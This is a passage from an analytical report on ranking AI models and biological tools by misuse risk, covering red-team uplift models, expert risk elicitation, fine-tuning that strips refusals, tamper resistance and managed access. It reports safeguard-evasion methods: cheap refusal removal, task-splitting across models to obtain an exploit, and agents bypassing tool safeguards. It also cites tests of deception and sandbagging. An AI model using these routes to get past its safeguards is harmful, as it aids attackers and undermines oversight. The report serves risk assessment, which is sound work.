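| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 70.2 |

WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, is the test in DeepSight closest to misuse. Most of the others concern the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or deliberately underperforms. Without WMDP, Kimi drops from first to fourth overall and GPT-4o leads. On WMDP alone, GPT-4o would fall to sixth and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to thirteenth. DeepSight's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model would help a malicious person most.

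Ranking models by their worst score would stop a good average from hiding a serious weakness, but every model in DeepSight scores worst on manipulation, so the ranking would depend on that test alone. The 14 models averaged 18.8% on manipulation, against about 95% on a test of whether they fake good behaviour during evaluations. These percentages don't show whether manipulation is the greater danger or just the harder test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety in one area doesn't carry over to another, which is a better use of the data than the overall rank.

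Irregular, the testing company that compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, has proposed a simpler index that measures only ability. In Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, testers group challenges by difficulty and plot the model's success rate for each group. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a chosen cutoff, such as 10%.

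Whether Astra and Sol tie depends on the cutoff. Astra's success rate was at least 30% on each of Irregular's easy, medium and hard groups of challenges, while Sol's was between 14% and 17%. Both failed every challenge in the hardest group. With a cutoff of 10%, both models reach the hard level. With a cutoff of 20%, Astra still reaches it, but Sol doesn't reach even the easy level. Irregular acknowledges that a single level loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one.

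Irregular then compares a model's levels with what particular attacks require. An attacker may have several routes to the same harm, each requiring different abilities, and a model poses the risk if it has all the abilities required for at least one route. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails can't attack a large company's network by itself. This rule makes more sense than an average, which would raise the model's score for the emails alone. But someone still has to decide which routes exist and what level of each ability they require.

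### Expert classification of biological tools

Like chatbots, the specialised tools that scientists use to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers designed refusals and content filters for chatbots, and these safeguards don't suit the specialised tools well. A ranking based on how often safeguards are broken would therefore leave most of these tools out.

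RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, built a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team defined eight categories of tools, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. The team found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 at the frontier. It then assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these into one score.

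| Result | Tools | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* notes that several of the Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

Availability plays much of the role here that safeguard strength plays in an index of chatbots. A powerful tool that only one laboratory can use gives outsiders little help, while anyone can run a tool with public code. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the Red tools are open source. Availability counts towards a tool's score, which may partly explain this figure, so it isn't independent evidence that open tools have more dangerous abilities.

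Three categories are enough to choose tools for closer study, which is the index's main purpose, but like developers' tiers they don't rank the tools within a category. A second team could test how reliable the boundaries are by sorting the same 57 tools without seeing the first team's results, then checking which tools changed category.

Assessing tools one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Zakaria warns that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan experiments, or builds it into an agent that repeats and improves designs. A novice who can't operate a tool alone may be able to use it through a chatbot. Progress in chatbots could therefore justify moving a tool to a higher category even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

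Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the assessments current. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools and screen them with a specialised language model before experts review them. It will also offer developers a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools, but doesn't intend the result as a safety certificate.

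The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a detailed public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them. But it means most outside researchers won't be able to check the index's individual ratings.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Unlike an index, which gives a score, a risk model estimates an amount of harm, such as deaths or dollars per year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers from AISI, shows how a developer could build a risk model from red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer and the numbers in the paper's examples are hypothetical.

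The method covers misuse by novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask during the whole project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer these requests despite its safeguards, and the developer records how long each red-teamer takes. Graders score every answer between 0 (no help) and 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

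The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning red-teamers would leave them little time to find weaknesses. When a red-teamer does something that would lead to a ban, the developer adds time to his total instead. The amount added depends on how long another team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The result is a curve showing how much extra time an attacker needs to get a given number of requests past the safeguards. It goes into an uplift model with these inputs:

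| Input | Symbol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, and damage per successful attempt | *a*, *D* | Expert judgement |
| How long people are willing to spend on an attempt | *f*(*t*) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success after time *t* without the AI system | *n*(*t*) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success after time *t* with the unprotected model | *u*(*t*) | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
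| Requests a person makes per day with the unprotected model | *Q* | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | *E*(*r*) | Red-team tests |

The model assumes that safeguards only slow people down. Someone with the unprotected model makes *r* requests in *r* ÷ *Q* days. Someone with the protected one makes the same requests in the same order but needs *E*(*r*) more days, and only then has the same chance of success. If *s*(*t*) is the chance of success with the protected system, then

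*s*(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r* ÷ *Q*).

To get the yearly harm, the developer averages the chance of success over the times people are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

harm with the system = *a* × *D* × ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The formula for harm without the system has *n*(*t*) in place of *s*(*t*). (The paper prints the curve for the unprotected model here, but under its definitions it should be the curve without AI.) The uplift is the difference between the two amounts of harm.

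Suppose 100 novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Without the model, 1% succeed. With the unprotected model, 2% would succeed after 50 days and 5% after 100. A novice who makes four requests a day needs 50 days to make 200 requests, and the red team finds that getting those 200 past the safeguards takes another 50 days. In 100 days with the protected model, he makes as much progress as he would in 50 days with the unprotected one. We should expect one success a year without the model, five with the unprotected model and two with the protected one. The safeguards cut the uplift from four extra successes a year to one.

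Clymer and colleagues designed the method to check whether one system's risk is below a limit, but developers could also use it to rank systems. Ranking would be easier in one important way, because it may not require accurate estimates of the number of attempts or the damage per success, which are extremely hard to make. If these quantities are the same for two systems, they multiply both results equally, so even a tenfold error in the damage estimate wouldn't change the order. This no longer holds if one system attracts more attackers or makes a successful attack more destructive. The model allows for neither, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts and treats time as the only thing the AI system changes.

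Some of the model's other assumptions could also change a ranking. If the safeguards waste a lot of time, the formula can give a person a lower chance of success with the system than without it. A sensible attacker would stop using the system, so a developer should treat a negative uplift as zero. The assumption that people keep making the same requests also leaves out attackers who learn which questions get through and change their plans.

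The approach works best against attackers whose projects take a long time. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the attacker may finish before the developer notices a new jailbreak. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assume that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk then takes about three months to pass the limit, so a developer who can respond within one month has time to act. That margin depends on invented settings, and a faster attack could remove it.

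Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can choose cautious versions of them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as one possible way to connect red-team results with decisions. Cautious estimates suit a developer checking its own system against a limit, but they can distort a ranking. If one developer uses cautious estimates and another uses best guesses, the first developer's system may rank as more dangerous because of that difference.

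### From test scores to attack probabilities

AISI's method relies on experts to estimate how much a capable model raises an attacker's chance of success. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to measure how well they can do this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, asked cybersecurity experts about creating and deploying malware, one step of an attack on a large company. It asked them to assume that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and then to estimate the group's chance with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges.

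The experts worked in two groups. For each task, they wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it. The table gives the revised estimates of the five experts who answered for every task. The times are those of the fastest human team.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
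| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For a model that can solve the hardest Cybench task, Group A expected a gain of 45 to 50 percentage points and Group B expected 13. Group A thought such a model would make up for the limited technical skills of many criminal groups. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained challenge, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A better Cybench score wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagreed about what the score means outside the test.

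The close agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks because the members had heard each other's arguments. The researchers had deliberately mixed people from different organisations in both groups, and dividing the same experts differently might have spread the estimates more evenly. The five answers for the hardest task average about 58%, but none of the experts gave an estimate close to that.

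The order of the estimates is more reliable than their size. Both groups thought a model able to solve the hardest task would help attackers more than one able to solve only the easiest. But nobody in Group A gave a higher estimate for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one, and two of the three gave a lower one. One of them thought the longer task was tedious and needed less creativity. The lower estimates are inconsistent, because a model whose limit is the harder task should also be able to solve the easier one. They also show that the time humans need to complete a task is an imperfect measure of how useful the skill is to an attacker.

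SaferAI later extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each estimates the economic damage per year:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

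To estimate the chance of success, the researchers break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. They assume that every step is necessary and multiply the chances of completing each one, given that the attacker completed the previous step. Small improvements at each step can therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 33% to 59%. If AI also increases the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker by 20% each, the expected damage rises to about 2.6 times its original level.

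Nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the process: the experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates and then estimate again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and give a best guess and a range for each. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times, to see how much the total damage could vary.

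The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. One expert's estimate was only a third of the starting value the researchers had supplied. This would mean that AI reduced the quantity, so the expert may have overlooked the starting value. Multiplying the factors together makes such disagreements worse. If each of the four factors could be double or half our estimate, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. Some of these errors should cancel in a ranking if the same experts judge every system.

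Human estimates are slow and expensive, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its estimate of total risk in the ransomware scenario could be less than a tenth of the humans'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model, which could put systems in the wrong order. A ranking shouldn't mix human estimates for one system with simulated ones for another.

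The best AI of 2025 increased the modelled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase didn't consistently favour amateurs or experts, and no single factor explained it. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. A ranking based on one scenario may therefore not hold for another. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, partly because they had to apply two hacking tests to steps the tests don't cover, such as deceiving an employee.

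Both SaferAI studies assume that the attacker has full access to the model's abilities, as in the last row of the table for A, B and C. Two systems with the same test scores therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one refuses every harmful request. The pilot study notes that the full chance of success is the chance of getting access multiplied by the chance of success with access, but it estimates only the second. Red-team results could help estimate the first. AISI's uplift model already uses these results, but it represents the chance of success as a single curve over time, while SaferAI estimates it step by step. Combining the two methods seems a promising way to rank systems as customers receive them.

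### The case for and against a single number

A single number is useful when people have more systems than they can examine. RAND and CLTR had over a thousand tools, too many to study in depth, and a composite score helped them choose where to start. A developer can also use a number in real units to judge whether a new safeguard is worth its cost, which isn't possible with a label such as High or Critical.

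Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts may both call a model "concerning" without realising that one expects a gain of 13 points and the other a gain of 50. Once they write the figures down, they can look for why they differ and perhaps design a test to settle it. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing detailed estimates despite their uncertainty.

The main argument against a single number is that it hides the choices made in calculating it. A reader who sees only that C scored 27 and A scored 18 can't tell that the order would reverse for an attacker who makes four attempts. Exact figures can also look more certain than they are. A developer could exploit both problems by choosing the formula that makes its own model look safest.

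Publishing the component scores along with the total would solve much of this. Readers could then try other rules for combining them and see which comparisons still hold. B outranks D under every reasonable rule, so a regulator can rely on that result without deciding how to weigh safeguards. The order of A, B and C depends on the rule, so the evaluator should say which attacker and harm each ordering applies to.

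The separate scores also help in choosing a remedy. A's developer should concentrate on preventing theft and persistent jailbreaking, because most of A's danger appears when its safeguards fail. C's developer could easily improve its model's refusals, but if the harm requires a capability of 50, better refusals would make little difference until the company releases a stronger model.

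## Tests repeated after fine-tuning and other changes

An AI system can change after evaluators have ranked it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and developers add tools and computing time to the models they host. Evaluators study the effect by testing a model, altering it and testing it again on the same tasks. They compare its rank as well as its score, because a change that adds ten points to every model does not change the ranking.

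For a fair comparison, testers must put equal effort into altering each model. If they alter only one, it may overtake the others in the ranking merely because they worked harder on it. They should also rerun the unaltered version alongside the altered ones.

### Lost refusals and new abilities

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals, which exposes abilities it already had, or by teaching it new abilities. Evaluators can separate these effects by testing the released model, a version without refusals, and a version without refusals that was also trained in a dangerous field. If the second version scores as high as the third, the extra training taught the model nothing useful to an attacker.

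Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Closed models are also vulnerable if the company sells a fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples compromised its safety training for less than $0.20.

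Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones haven't proved much harder to alter. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The creator of the software they used said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also claimed 13 million downloads of models altered with his software, so most users don't need to alter a model themselves.

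Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion about biology. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes a 2026 study in which her team evaluated several open-weight models. She says their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra gives no scores or prices, so readers can't use her account to rank the models. It does suggest that an open-weight model shouldn't rank much lower than a closed one for misuse potential just because it refuses harmful requests. She adds that getting information is one small step towards an attack, and that nobody can easily test the whole path.

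AI models differ widely, as released, in how often they refuse dangerous biology questions. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. No open-weight model tested refused as many as half of the questions. Open-weight models therefore start with weaker refusals, which an attacker can also remove.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes removing refusals from the largest models as uncertain and often harmful to their performance. A model that stops refusing but becomes less accurate could fall in a ranking by ability.

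### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tested both effects of fine-tuning before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a skilled attacker might. OpenAI assumed that the attacker could spend a million dollars or more on computing and had training methods as good as its own, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

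The researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which did not refuse requests in the biology tests, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

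| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written questions on making biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
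| Average of SecureBio's four tests | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |

On the written questions about biological weapons, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert score of about 20% and matched competing open-weight models. On troubleshooting unpublished protocols, both versions beat those models, so gpt-oss ranked first with or without fine-tuning.

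Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Extra training was less successful at improving protocol debugging, where the model was weakest. Wallace and colleagues built a set of examples for this task, but the model still fell short of experts.

Fine-tuning helped even less with hacking. The released model had never refused these tests, so fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It failed mostly because it was poor at general skills such as persistence and time management, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

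According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High tier in either field even after this fine-tuning. The attempt to raise the model's tier was well funded, but it may have missed some of the model's potential because the training sets were small and the supporting software was simple.

The order among open-weight models is less certain, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them all the same tools. On SecureBio's tests, a gain of more than five points for DeepSeek would have reversed the order, and equal treatment might well have produced one. The unequal treatment was useful for OpenAI's decision about release, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. If another model still scored higher, OpenAI could be fairly confident that model was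 more capable. But the unequal treatment is a serious flaw for anyone ranking all four models.

Other developers have been slow to adopt tests suited to open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four proposed practices, and most met none. Guerra's study is a partial independent check on OpenAI's approach, since her team examined several models and how easily their safeguards could be removed. A full repetition would fine-tune every model for the same dangerous tasks with the same budget.

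### The safety gap

FAR.AI has proposed a measure of how much more dangerous a model becomes when it loses its safeguards. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) begin with what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the weapons knowledge test that DeepSight used. Compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests that the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after safeguards are removed.

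The hypothetical models below show why the gap can matter more than the score at release.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Compliance before removal | 20% | 10% |
| Compliance after removal | 95% | 95% |
| Effective dangerous capability before | 8 | 8 |
| Effective dangerous capability after | 38 | 76 |
| Safety gap | 30 | 68 |

The two models tie at release because the larger one's better refusals offset its greater knowledge. Without those refusals, it scores twice as high. When both models comply equally, their ranking depends only on accuracy.

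Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap between released versions of Meta's Llama 3 models and versions without safeguards, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The released versions tended to refuse dangerous requests, while those without safeguards usually complied. Larger models knew more of the answers, so the gap widened with size. Fine-tuning on only 51 examples was enough to produce this result. A developer that makes its model larger but keeps the same kind of refusals may therefore increase the danger much more than tests of the released version suggest.

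The measure is easy to calculate and compare, but multiplying the two percentages counts correct guesses as dangerous capability. WMDP-Bio gives four possible answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right. If it also complies with every request, its effective dangerous capability is 25, although it can't help anyone. We can correct for guessing by subtracting 25 points from accuracy and dividing by 75. The small model's accuracy then falls from 40% to 20%, and the large model's from 80% to about 73%. This makes the large model almost four times as dangerous by this measure instead of twice, though the order is the same.

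Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than giving someone useful instructions, so the measure may still overstate how much a model can help. But it may understate the danger too, because the toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards and uses small data sets. The finding also comes from one family of models, in which size and ability rise together. Between families, a smaller model can know more than a larger one, so a model's size is a poor substitute for testing it.

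### Models built to resist alteration

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. If they succeeded, refusals could count almost as much in ranking an open-weight model as in ranking a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a safeguard has to survive hostile fine-tuning to remain useful once anyone can download the model.

Researchers generally measure resistance by counting the fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the weights) it takes for the dangerous ability to return. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares ordinary refusal training with TAR, a method that trains a model to resist later harmful training. Other developers filter dangerous material out of the original training data so the model never learns it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining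 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on biological models and cites an earlier result for general language models.

| Protection | Alteration needed to defeat it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | A few steps |
| TAR | Hundreds of steps or more |
| Filtered training data, general language models | Up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens |
| Filtered training data, protein models | Less than $100 of computing |
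| Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training | As few as ten unrelated examples, for the best methods |

Filtering resisted far more fine-tuning steps than refusal training, but 10,000 steps needn't be expensive. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about nine hours and, at $3 an hour, cost about $27. A model 100 times larger would cost about $2,700. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable data, which could be the harder part for a novice.

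The experiment on protein models also found that the cost of reversing a safeguard rises with the model's size. These models learn patterns from protein sequences, and scientists can use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers estimated that restoring a filtered model's abilities with viral proteins would still cost less than $100.

Filtering only part of the material may give little protection. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. With refusals removed, the two models performed about equally well in biology. Because gpt-oss still had about half the data in those sets, this result isn't evidence against thorough filtering.

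*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that unlearning techniques hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, which would explain why a little unrelated training can bring it back. Even if a developer did remove the knowledge, a capable model could still use the same information if a user supplied it in a prompt. The same objection may apply to filtering, though finding the information would take the user some effort.

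A defence can also look strong because testers stop attacking too soon. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models in *A Few Steps Further*, and kept training the models after the point where earlier evaluations would have ended. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model finished more harmful than at release. On Llama 3.1, the fastest training made the defended models almost as harmful as the undefended one.

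The defences weren't equally weak, however. One kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. A harmfulness score alone overstates what an attacker gains from a model that complies with harmful requests but is much less capable. Testers should therefore report ability alongside harmfulness as the training continues, as Zloczower and colleagues did.

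The useful result for a ranking is the cost of restoring a given level of ability. A filtered model that is otherwise stronger than an unfiltered one might rank below it for someone with $20 and above it for someone with $2,000. Guerra doubts that developers will ever produce fully tamper-resistant safeguards. Current results support only the hope that some defences will stop people with little money, skill or patience.

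Better AI assistants could weaken that protection too. An attacker needs less skill if an agent can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, and the remaining obstacle is then mostly the cost of computing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* identifies this as a way for general-purpose models to make specialised biological models more dangerous. Novices who cannot alter a biological model's weights today could find it easy next year with a better assistant.

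### New tools and larger computing budgets

A model's misuse potential can also rise without any change to its weights if people connect it to a search engine, run it inside better agent software or let it work for longer. These changes resemble elicitation within a single evaluation, but they happen after the developer has published its results.

Biological software is a particular concern because an agent can help novices operate specialised tools and experts try more designs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) therefore recommends testing agents and tools together, including testing whether an agent can rebuild an ability that a tool's developer deliberately removed.

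Agents have made some progress on the easier parts of this work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could carry out initial interactions with specialised tools, and recommended further tests of agents' ability to design. In RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), eight agents had to design DNA segments, operate a benchtop machine that makes DNA and write laboratory protocols. Their performance varied, and although all eight produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts, such a design is still a long way from a working virus.

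Adding tools could easily change the order of models. The models that know most aren't always the best at using software, as Beam's very different ranks on written questions and DNA design showed. An evaluator with only the written results would have a poor idea of which model became most dangerous inside an agent.

The Forum cites experimental work in which researchers concluded that safeguards in the biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. A developer that adds a biological tool to its product therefore needs to repeat its safeguard tests as well as its capability tests.

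How much extra computing power helps depends on how the model uses it. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the results. In hacking, letting the model generate several possible actions at each step and choose the best helped only slightly.

Repeated attempts were potentially more useful, though expensive. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live network would probably be noticed long before finishing. Allowing more attempts might therefore raise a model's rank for the first kind of attacker and hardly affect it for the second.

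These results come from a 2025 model. AISI later found that newer models gain disproportionately from extra computing, so evaluators shouldn't assume it will help them as little as it helped the 2025 model.

### What survives, and when to test again

A ranking of open-weight models by refusal rate probably won't hold once a determined attacker modifies them. The rates may differ by 50 points or more at release, but once they fall close to zero, the models can be ranked only by ability. Refusals matter more for closed models because outsiders can't alter the weights directly, although a fine-tuning service lets them do so indirectly to some extent.

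Rankings based on what models can do when they don't refuse are more stable, particularly when the gaps are large. If model A scores *d* points higher than model B, B overtakes A only if the changes raise B's score by over *d* points more than they raise A's. A five-point lead on a biology test could disappear when testers give the weaker model a browser. A much larger lead in hacking should usually survive, given how little OpenAI gained from fine-tuning.

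TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports such a lead. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, reached step 11. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Better agent software might bring GLM-5.2 level with Kimi K3, but either model would need a much larger improvement to match the US models. Later steps are also harder, so the step counts understate the difference.

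Evaluators can't repeat every test after every small update. They could reserve full retests for changes that might plausibly close the gap between neighbouring models or take a model across a threshold. The evidence from fine-tuning and added tools suggests these triggers:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model, or someone publishes a specialised version | Refusals, and ability in the fields affected |
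| Removing a safeguard becomes much cheaper or easier | Ability without the safeguard, and the new cost of removal |
| The model gains a tool or better agent software | The model and the new software together, on tasks that require both |
| Users can afford much more computing time | All the models being compared, at the larger budget |
| A stronger open-weight model appears | Marginal risk, using the new model as the baseline |

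The last trigger is the release of another model. Kimi K3 made GLM-5.2 less important as a source of extra hacking ability, even though GLM-5.2 itself had not changed. A stronger open-weight model can also make closed ones easier to attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the monitoring a closed model's developer would apply. A major open-weight release is therefore a reason to repeat red-team tests on closed systems too.

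If a retest of a hosted model is worrying, the developer can restrict the model. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so they need to anticipate alterations before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The developer should also test it with the best tools and the largest computing budget that an attacker could plausibly obtain, and leave some margin for tools that don't exist yet.

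## The same model under different terms of access

A hosted model can move up or down a ranking without being retrained or given new tools, because its developer decides who may use it and for what. Several companies now give the stronger or less restricted version of a model only to vetted users, a practice called managed access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the clearest case, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only certain US organisations could use it at its launch in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

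### Fable and Mythos

A probe screens all of Fable's traffic for cyber misuse by monitoring the model's internal activity, and a separate model then helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes that Fable performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such tasks. Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off is Anthropic's strongest cyber model.

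| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser, in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |
| Most serious grade of exploit, on open-source software | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Attempts that found any flaw, on open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

If we rank by weights, Fable 5.1 ties with Mythos 5.1 and ranks above Opus 5. But Anthropic advises security professionals whose work Fable blocks to use Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program. A vetted user can therefore get more offensive help from Opus 5 than from Fable, so the order reverses entirely because of the terms of access.

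Fable isn't fully equivalent to Opus 4.8, because it lets anyone look for flaws in source code. It blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. The source code exception may matter less than it seems, because the three models in the table find flaws about equally often. Mythos 5.1 leads mainly in turning flaws into exploits, which Fable blocks.

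Attackers can also combine Fable with other models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, sent Fable over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models would have done about as well without Fable. If that is wrong, Fable adds some risk that testing Fable alone would miss.

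The same weights also serve a third group of users through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. These customers get some of the model's ability to find flaws but can't ask it for whatever they like.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 for most biology requests. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement is about the weights, so it doesn't measure how much less help a Fable customer gets than a vetted Mythos user.

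### GPT-6 Astra from September to November

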